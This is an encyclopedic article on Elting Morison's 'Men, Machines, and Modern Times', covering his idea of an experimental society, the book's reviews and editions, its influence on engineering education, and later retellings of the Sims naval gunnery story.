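His doubts about the computer in that interview were more about understanding it. Visitors to the Chicago world's fair in the 1890s could see what a steam engine was doing, but someone looking at a computer can hardly tell what is going on inside. He also feared a "programmed environment" designed only for technical convenience, whose inhabitants would no longer have the energy to change the machinery and would live in it like drones. He thought many people would rather have interesting work than more free time to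 spend money.

### "Some proposals"

In the last chapter Morison considers all machines together rather than one at a time. In a passage that Marx and colleagues reprint, he raises the fear that the whole has become too complicated to control, and suggests that its size, intricacy and "internal rate of change" may also make it hard for people to live fully within it. Three years later he expressed the same worry in biblical terms to an MIT commission on education. He said that people were no longer in the position of Job, struggling with an almighty God, but had that power themselves, and that "we have to manage the plant".

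Morison's answer was an "experimental society". In his 1950 lecture, he had treated the innovation as good and the problem as how to get people to accept it. In an experimental society, the innovation is tested too and may prove unsatisfactory, and the experience of people who dislike living with it counts as evidence. This answers much of the objection that people may be right to resist an innovation.

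The idea depends on trials small enough to abandon. A factory can test a new layout in one building, but a railroad or a telephone network is of little use until it is large, and by then too many people rely on it to withdraw it easily. The society also needs a standard for judging the results. Morison offered one in 1985, when he said that "the reference point is man." He meant that people should first decide what sort of life they want and then build machinery to support it. He disliked the opposite order, in which engineers work out how to reach the moon and other people look for a reason to go afterward.

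By then Morison had visited Volvo's plants in Sweden, where the company had replaced part of its Detroit-style assembly line with smaller plants and found them more effective. He had also seen about 180 people run a process that 500 or 600 struggled with at another factory, and had heard that the best size for a factory was between 180 and 200 people. These are anecdotes, and the two factories may have differed in much besides size. Walt Disney's first plan for EPCOT in Florida, a model town that would keep testing new technology to find out what made a good community, came closer to what Morison wanted. Disney's successors built an amusement park instead, which Morison thought sensible for their purposes because the town would never have earned as much.

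Morison also wanted to begin with teaching, by having colleges give mixed classes a real problem such as the shortage of kidney dialysis machines at the time. Students would have to ask who should pay for the machines, whether engineers could make a cheaper one, and which patients should come first. He had stopped believing in separate efforts to broaden engineers or to interest humanists in technology, and he advised a young engineer to find a friend in history or philosophy and work on one problem together.

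Morison said scholars had learned something about how people and machines affect each other but had been "unable to use that information very effectively" to make the relationship more harmonious. He doubted that an act of will could reverse the drift toward large, centralized systems. In his view, people would agree on how to proceed only if they had a clear and widely understood view of what they were trying to accomplish, which was the same idea as his "grand object" of 1950. He no longer expected anyone to define that object for the whole human race, but hoped that experiments might at least show what people need to live satisfied lives.

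## How was the book reviewed, reissued and used?

### Early reviews and an award

Caltech's magazine, *Engineering and Science*, which had printed the book's best-known chapter, a lecture on gunnery, sixteen years earlier, ran a friendly unsigned notice. The reviewer praised Morison's "lively essays" and added in a footnote that the gunnery lecture had become the most popular article the magazine had ever run. The reviewer took Morison's problem to be how to make the passage from old to new "easy and rapid" in a world of constant change. This account is incomplete, because Morison also wanted people to be able to try a new thing and turn it down.

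The historian Thomas Hughes reviewed the book more closely a year later in *Nuclear Applications*, a journal for nuclear engineers. In *Provocative and Convincing* (1967), he complained that many histories of technology went unread because they only recorded events in order, and engineers and industrialists found nothing in them that matched their own experience. Hughes found Morison's essays true to experience, and partly credited the time Morison had spent among MIT's scientists and engineers. He also liked Morison's use of psychology and sociology, especially in contrasting Bradley Fiske, who invented the telescope sight, with Sims, who fought to get a new method adopted.

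Hughes had two objections. One concerned the five points to which Morison reduces the gunnery story:

1. The idea comes partly by chance, to a prepared mind, in surroundings that already contain everything needed.
2. Other people, with other purposes, have supplied the parts.
3. People who care more about results than about devices put the parts together.
4. Opponents resist because they honestly disbelieve the claims, want to protect their own equipment, or want to preserve the society they belong to.
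5. A superior force from outside that society breaks the deadlock.

Hughes thought Morison's list ran in too straight a line from invention to innovation, with "too little recycling". He presumably meant that people who use a device find faults in it and send it back for more work. The history of Fiske's sight supports his criticism, since the inventing continued long after the first trials, while in Morison's list it is over before the argument starts. In the same review, Hughes praised Morison for seeing chance and chaos where others saw a simple sequence. Both remarks are fair, since the stories are full of accidents and the summary omits most of them.

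Hughes's other objection was that the Navy did not always resist new technology. He accepted Morison's picture for the two cases in the book, but pointed out that the Navy was very receptive during the arms race on the eve of the First World War. Hughes was then writing a biography of Elmer Sperry, whose gyroscopic compasses the Navy bought in those years, so he knew the service as an inventor's customer. Morison had studied two famous disputes, which were likely to make the Navy look resistant. The arms race also suggests a cause of resistance that Morison neglected. The Navy had little reason to fear falling behind when it rejected the *Wampanoag*, because it was shrinking in peacetime, or when it rebuffed Sims, because it had just won a war.

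The philosopher Dale Riepe reviewed the book in *Technology and Culture* in 1967, according to the bibliography printed with the essays by Marx and colleagues. He reviewed it together with *The Evolving Society*, a collection edited by Alice Mary Hilton, and Cornelius Benjamin's *Science, Technology, and Human Values*. This grouped Morison with writers on technology and values, which suits his last chapter better than his chapters on guns and steel.

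The book also won the McKinsey Award of the Academy of Management, the professional association of management scholars, according to MIT News. The award probably went to more than one book a year. *Management News and Notes* (1964) names at least three honored in the 1963 round, including Joseph McGuire's *Business and Society* and a work on information systems. Still, Morison was a historian whose main examples were a lieutenant and a warship, so management scholars evidently thought his account of resistance applied to companies.

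### Editions

The 1966 hardback had 235 pages and cost $5.95. The MIT Press published a paperback in March 1968. A 1974 issue has the same number of pages as the hardback, so Morison seems not to have revised the book.

The Paris publisher France-Empire issued a French book by Morison, *Technique et tradition*, in 1970. It is probably a translation of *Men, Machines, and Modern Times*, because the title fits that book's theme and would hardly suit his biographies of Admiral Sims and the statesman Henry Stimson. Morison's other major book on technology, *From Know-How to Nowhere*, did not appear until 1974.

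The MIT Press issued a fiftieth-anniversary edition of *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* in August 2016, with a foreword by Rosalind Williams, a historian of technology at MIT. The e-book also lists a contribution by Leo Marx, the cultural historian whom Morison had recruited to MIT's new program in the 1970s. The new edition has the same eight chapters, and a library record gives its length as 344 pages.

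The publisher's description of the book has changed more than the chapters have. The description for the 1968 paperback presents the book as a study of technological change, the "fission" it causes in society, and society's reaction. The one for the 2016 edition begins with people who have trouble adapting to new technology, then mentions the story of the gunners holding horses that are no longer there and "the three stages of users' resistance to change".

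The people who resisted Sims were officials in Washington, so "users" is the wrong word for them. They ignored, rebutted and insulted him, and one of their bureaus had designed the equipment he was criticizing. The sailors who used the guns learned continuous-aim firing within months. A reader who starts from the newer description will expect a book about ordinary people struggling with machines, but Morison was more interested in the people who decide which machines others get.

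At the MIT memorial in 1995, Marx described what he valued in Morison. He argued, in remarks printed by Marx and colleagues, that Morison's outlook came from Puritan New England, where people honored practical work as the means to a good life but ranked spiritual ends above it. Morison's family included both a clergyman and a great bridge engineer. Marx thought Morison kept the old ranking in secular form, treating technical power as vitally important but never as the highest value. This helps explain why Morison kept asking groups to settle on a "grand object" before they argued about devices, but it is less useful as a guide to what that object should be. Marx noticed that Morison's own wording was more modest than his interpreters'. By 1974 Morison was asking only "how to organize a technological world we can live in".

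### Engineering education

At the same memorial, Hughes used the last chapter of *Men, Machines, and Modern Times* as the basis for a program to train engineers. He began with the passage in which Morison fears that people have made an artificial environment too complicated to control. In his 1967 review, Hughes had called Morison's plea for more control over that environment convincing. By 1995 he wanted engineers to design and shape the manufactured world, because "control is too aggressive a word".

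Marx and colleagues print Hughes's talk in full. Hughes argued that people express their values in the machines and structures they build, much as they do in art and architecture, and that everyone else then has to live among the results. Engineers therefore make choices about values whether they mean to or not. In his view, their schooling prepares them badly for this because it consists largely of focused problems with elegant solutions, while building a highway or a hospital also involves neighbors, politicians and environmental limits. He wanted engineers and humanists to study such projects together, and his precedent was the mixed team of Project Troy, on which Morison had served in 1950.

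Hughes's main current example was Boston's Central Artery and Tunnel, a huge project to put a highway underground. Fred Salvucci, an engineer who became the state's transportation secretary, had seen his immigrant grandmother lose her home to an earlier road. He routed the new tunnel so that it would not come up in East Boston and destroy houses there. Hughes thought Morison would have enjoyed writing a case history about Salvucci.

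The project had mixed results. Broad consultation spared the neighborhood's homes, but the project ran billions of dollars over budget, and in 2006 ceiling panels in one of its tunnels fell on a car and killed a passenger. Federal investigators traced the collapse to the epoxy that held the ceiling's anchor bolts. Choosing the right epoxy was a narrow technical problem of the kind that traditional engineering courses teach students to solve well.

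Hughes's proposal also addresses only part of Morison's fear. A team can shape one tunnel, perhaps humanely, but Morison was worried about all the systems taken together, which no team designs.

Joel Moses, MIT's provost, suggested a different way of broadening engineers. He wanted a degree made up of about nine subjects in engineering and nine in one field of the humanities, arts or social sciences, so that a student might graduate in "Mechanical Engineering with History". Hughes's approach of having several kinds of people work on one project was closer to Morison's own later advice that engineers should team up with friends in the humanities.

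Morison's influence on teaching beyond MIT is hard to judge. In *Morison, Elting Elmore*, Goodbody writes that his theories "have influenced most schools that teach engineering or the sciences", but she names none besides his own.

### The gunnery story on its own

Outside universities, people have mostly used the gunnery chapter (pages 17 to 44, about an eighth of the original book), and they have changed its lesson.

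John Lienhard retold Morison's gunnery story on public radio in the University of Houston's *Fire-control*. He cites Morison for the 1899 target practice and credits much of the rest to an unpublished manuscript provided by Norman Duncan of Houston. His hero is the unknown British sailor who first kept his gun moving with the ship. Percy Scott then recognized the idea and Sims championed it. Lienhard asks how organizations might get through these three steps of invention, recognition and championing faster, and he blames the delay on "mental strait-jackets" that keep people from seeing new possibilities. Morison thought the resisters had sensed a real threat, since better gunnery did upset the Navy's ranks and careers. If Morison was right, showing people the possibilities more clearly could make them resist harder.

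In June 2012 BJ Armstrong, a naval officer with a master's degree in military history, told Sims's story to more than 230 junior officers and sailors in Norfolk, Virginia, and about 200 more online. The USNI Blog's *A Junior Officer and a Discovery* prints the first part of the talk, which presents Sims as a junior leader who changed the Navy "from his stateroom on a ship". Armstrong doesn't mention Morison in that part and may have worked from other sources, so the talk is better evidence that the story was still being told than that people were reading the book.

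Armstrong overstates how isolated both reformers were. He describes Scott as a bit of a pariah who was sent to China because of a feud with an admiral and couldn't get anyone to see that his method mattered. But the British fleet's scores in the 1901 prize firing suggest that many people in the Royal Navy were learning to shoot well by then.

Armstrong stressed persistence. His slides, *Junior Leader Innovation*, introduce "grit" as researchers' term for the ability to stick with something. He used the word again in the title of a Small Wars Journal article, *Disruptive Thinkers* (2012), part of a debate that began when another officer argued that the military needed more disruptive thinkers. Sims certainly persisted, with thirteen reports in two years, but Morison thought the reformers had argued so aggressively that their opponents could not give way without humiliation. A young officer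 who learns only about grit could easily repeat that mistake.

Armstrong gave the problem some attention. He told his audience that Sims had strong opinions, and he called the last installment *Expertise, Voice, Grit, and Listening*. He later told the story at a U.S. Special Operations Command conference, where generals and admirals sat at the front table. He explained on the U.S. Naval Institute blog that he had changed the ending for that talk to ask what senior officers and an innovator's peers should do. That question includes people whom the story of a lone lieutenant leaves out, such as Admiral Remey, who made sure Sims's papers reached Washington.

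Writers on defense procurement have been more interested in Morison's five points. Acquisition Talk's *The process of military innovation* quotes them and finds the same pattern in the atomic bomb, ballistic missiles, the jeep, the P-51 fighter, drones and several other weapons. The blog's writer notes that the first three points concern the technology and the last two changing an institution. He concludes that a new weapon may need a powerful outsider's backing and may not get it. Unlike most people who retell the story, he also discusses Morison's larger worry that no society can reform itself and the adaptive society Morison hoped for, but he leaves out Morison's criticism of the reformers.

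His list of weapons does little to confirm the pattern. It includes only weapons that the military eventually adopted, so it can't show how often officials were right to block something. The atomic bomb is also a poor example, because President Roosevelt backed the work early and there was no established bureau of atomic weapons to overcome. The post also greatly exaggerates the improvement in gunnery, which it calls "literally" a thousandfold. A thousand times the American hit rate in the Spanish-American War would be thirteen hits for every shot fired, and Morison's rough estimate was far lower.

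The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought the gunnery story to a wider audience on his firm's podcast, and Acquisition Talk's *A story on how military innovation is stifled* (2022) printed his version. Andreessen presents the book as a study of how "the status quo of society" reacts when science enters it, and says Morison centers the whole book on Sims. Gunnery is a convenient example for someone who invests in new technology, because the new method was much better than the old one and the officials who called it impossible were wrong. Pasteurization, which the book also discusses, would have been a more awkward example because some of its opponents had a reasonable point.
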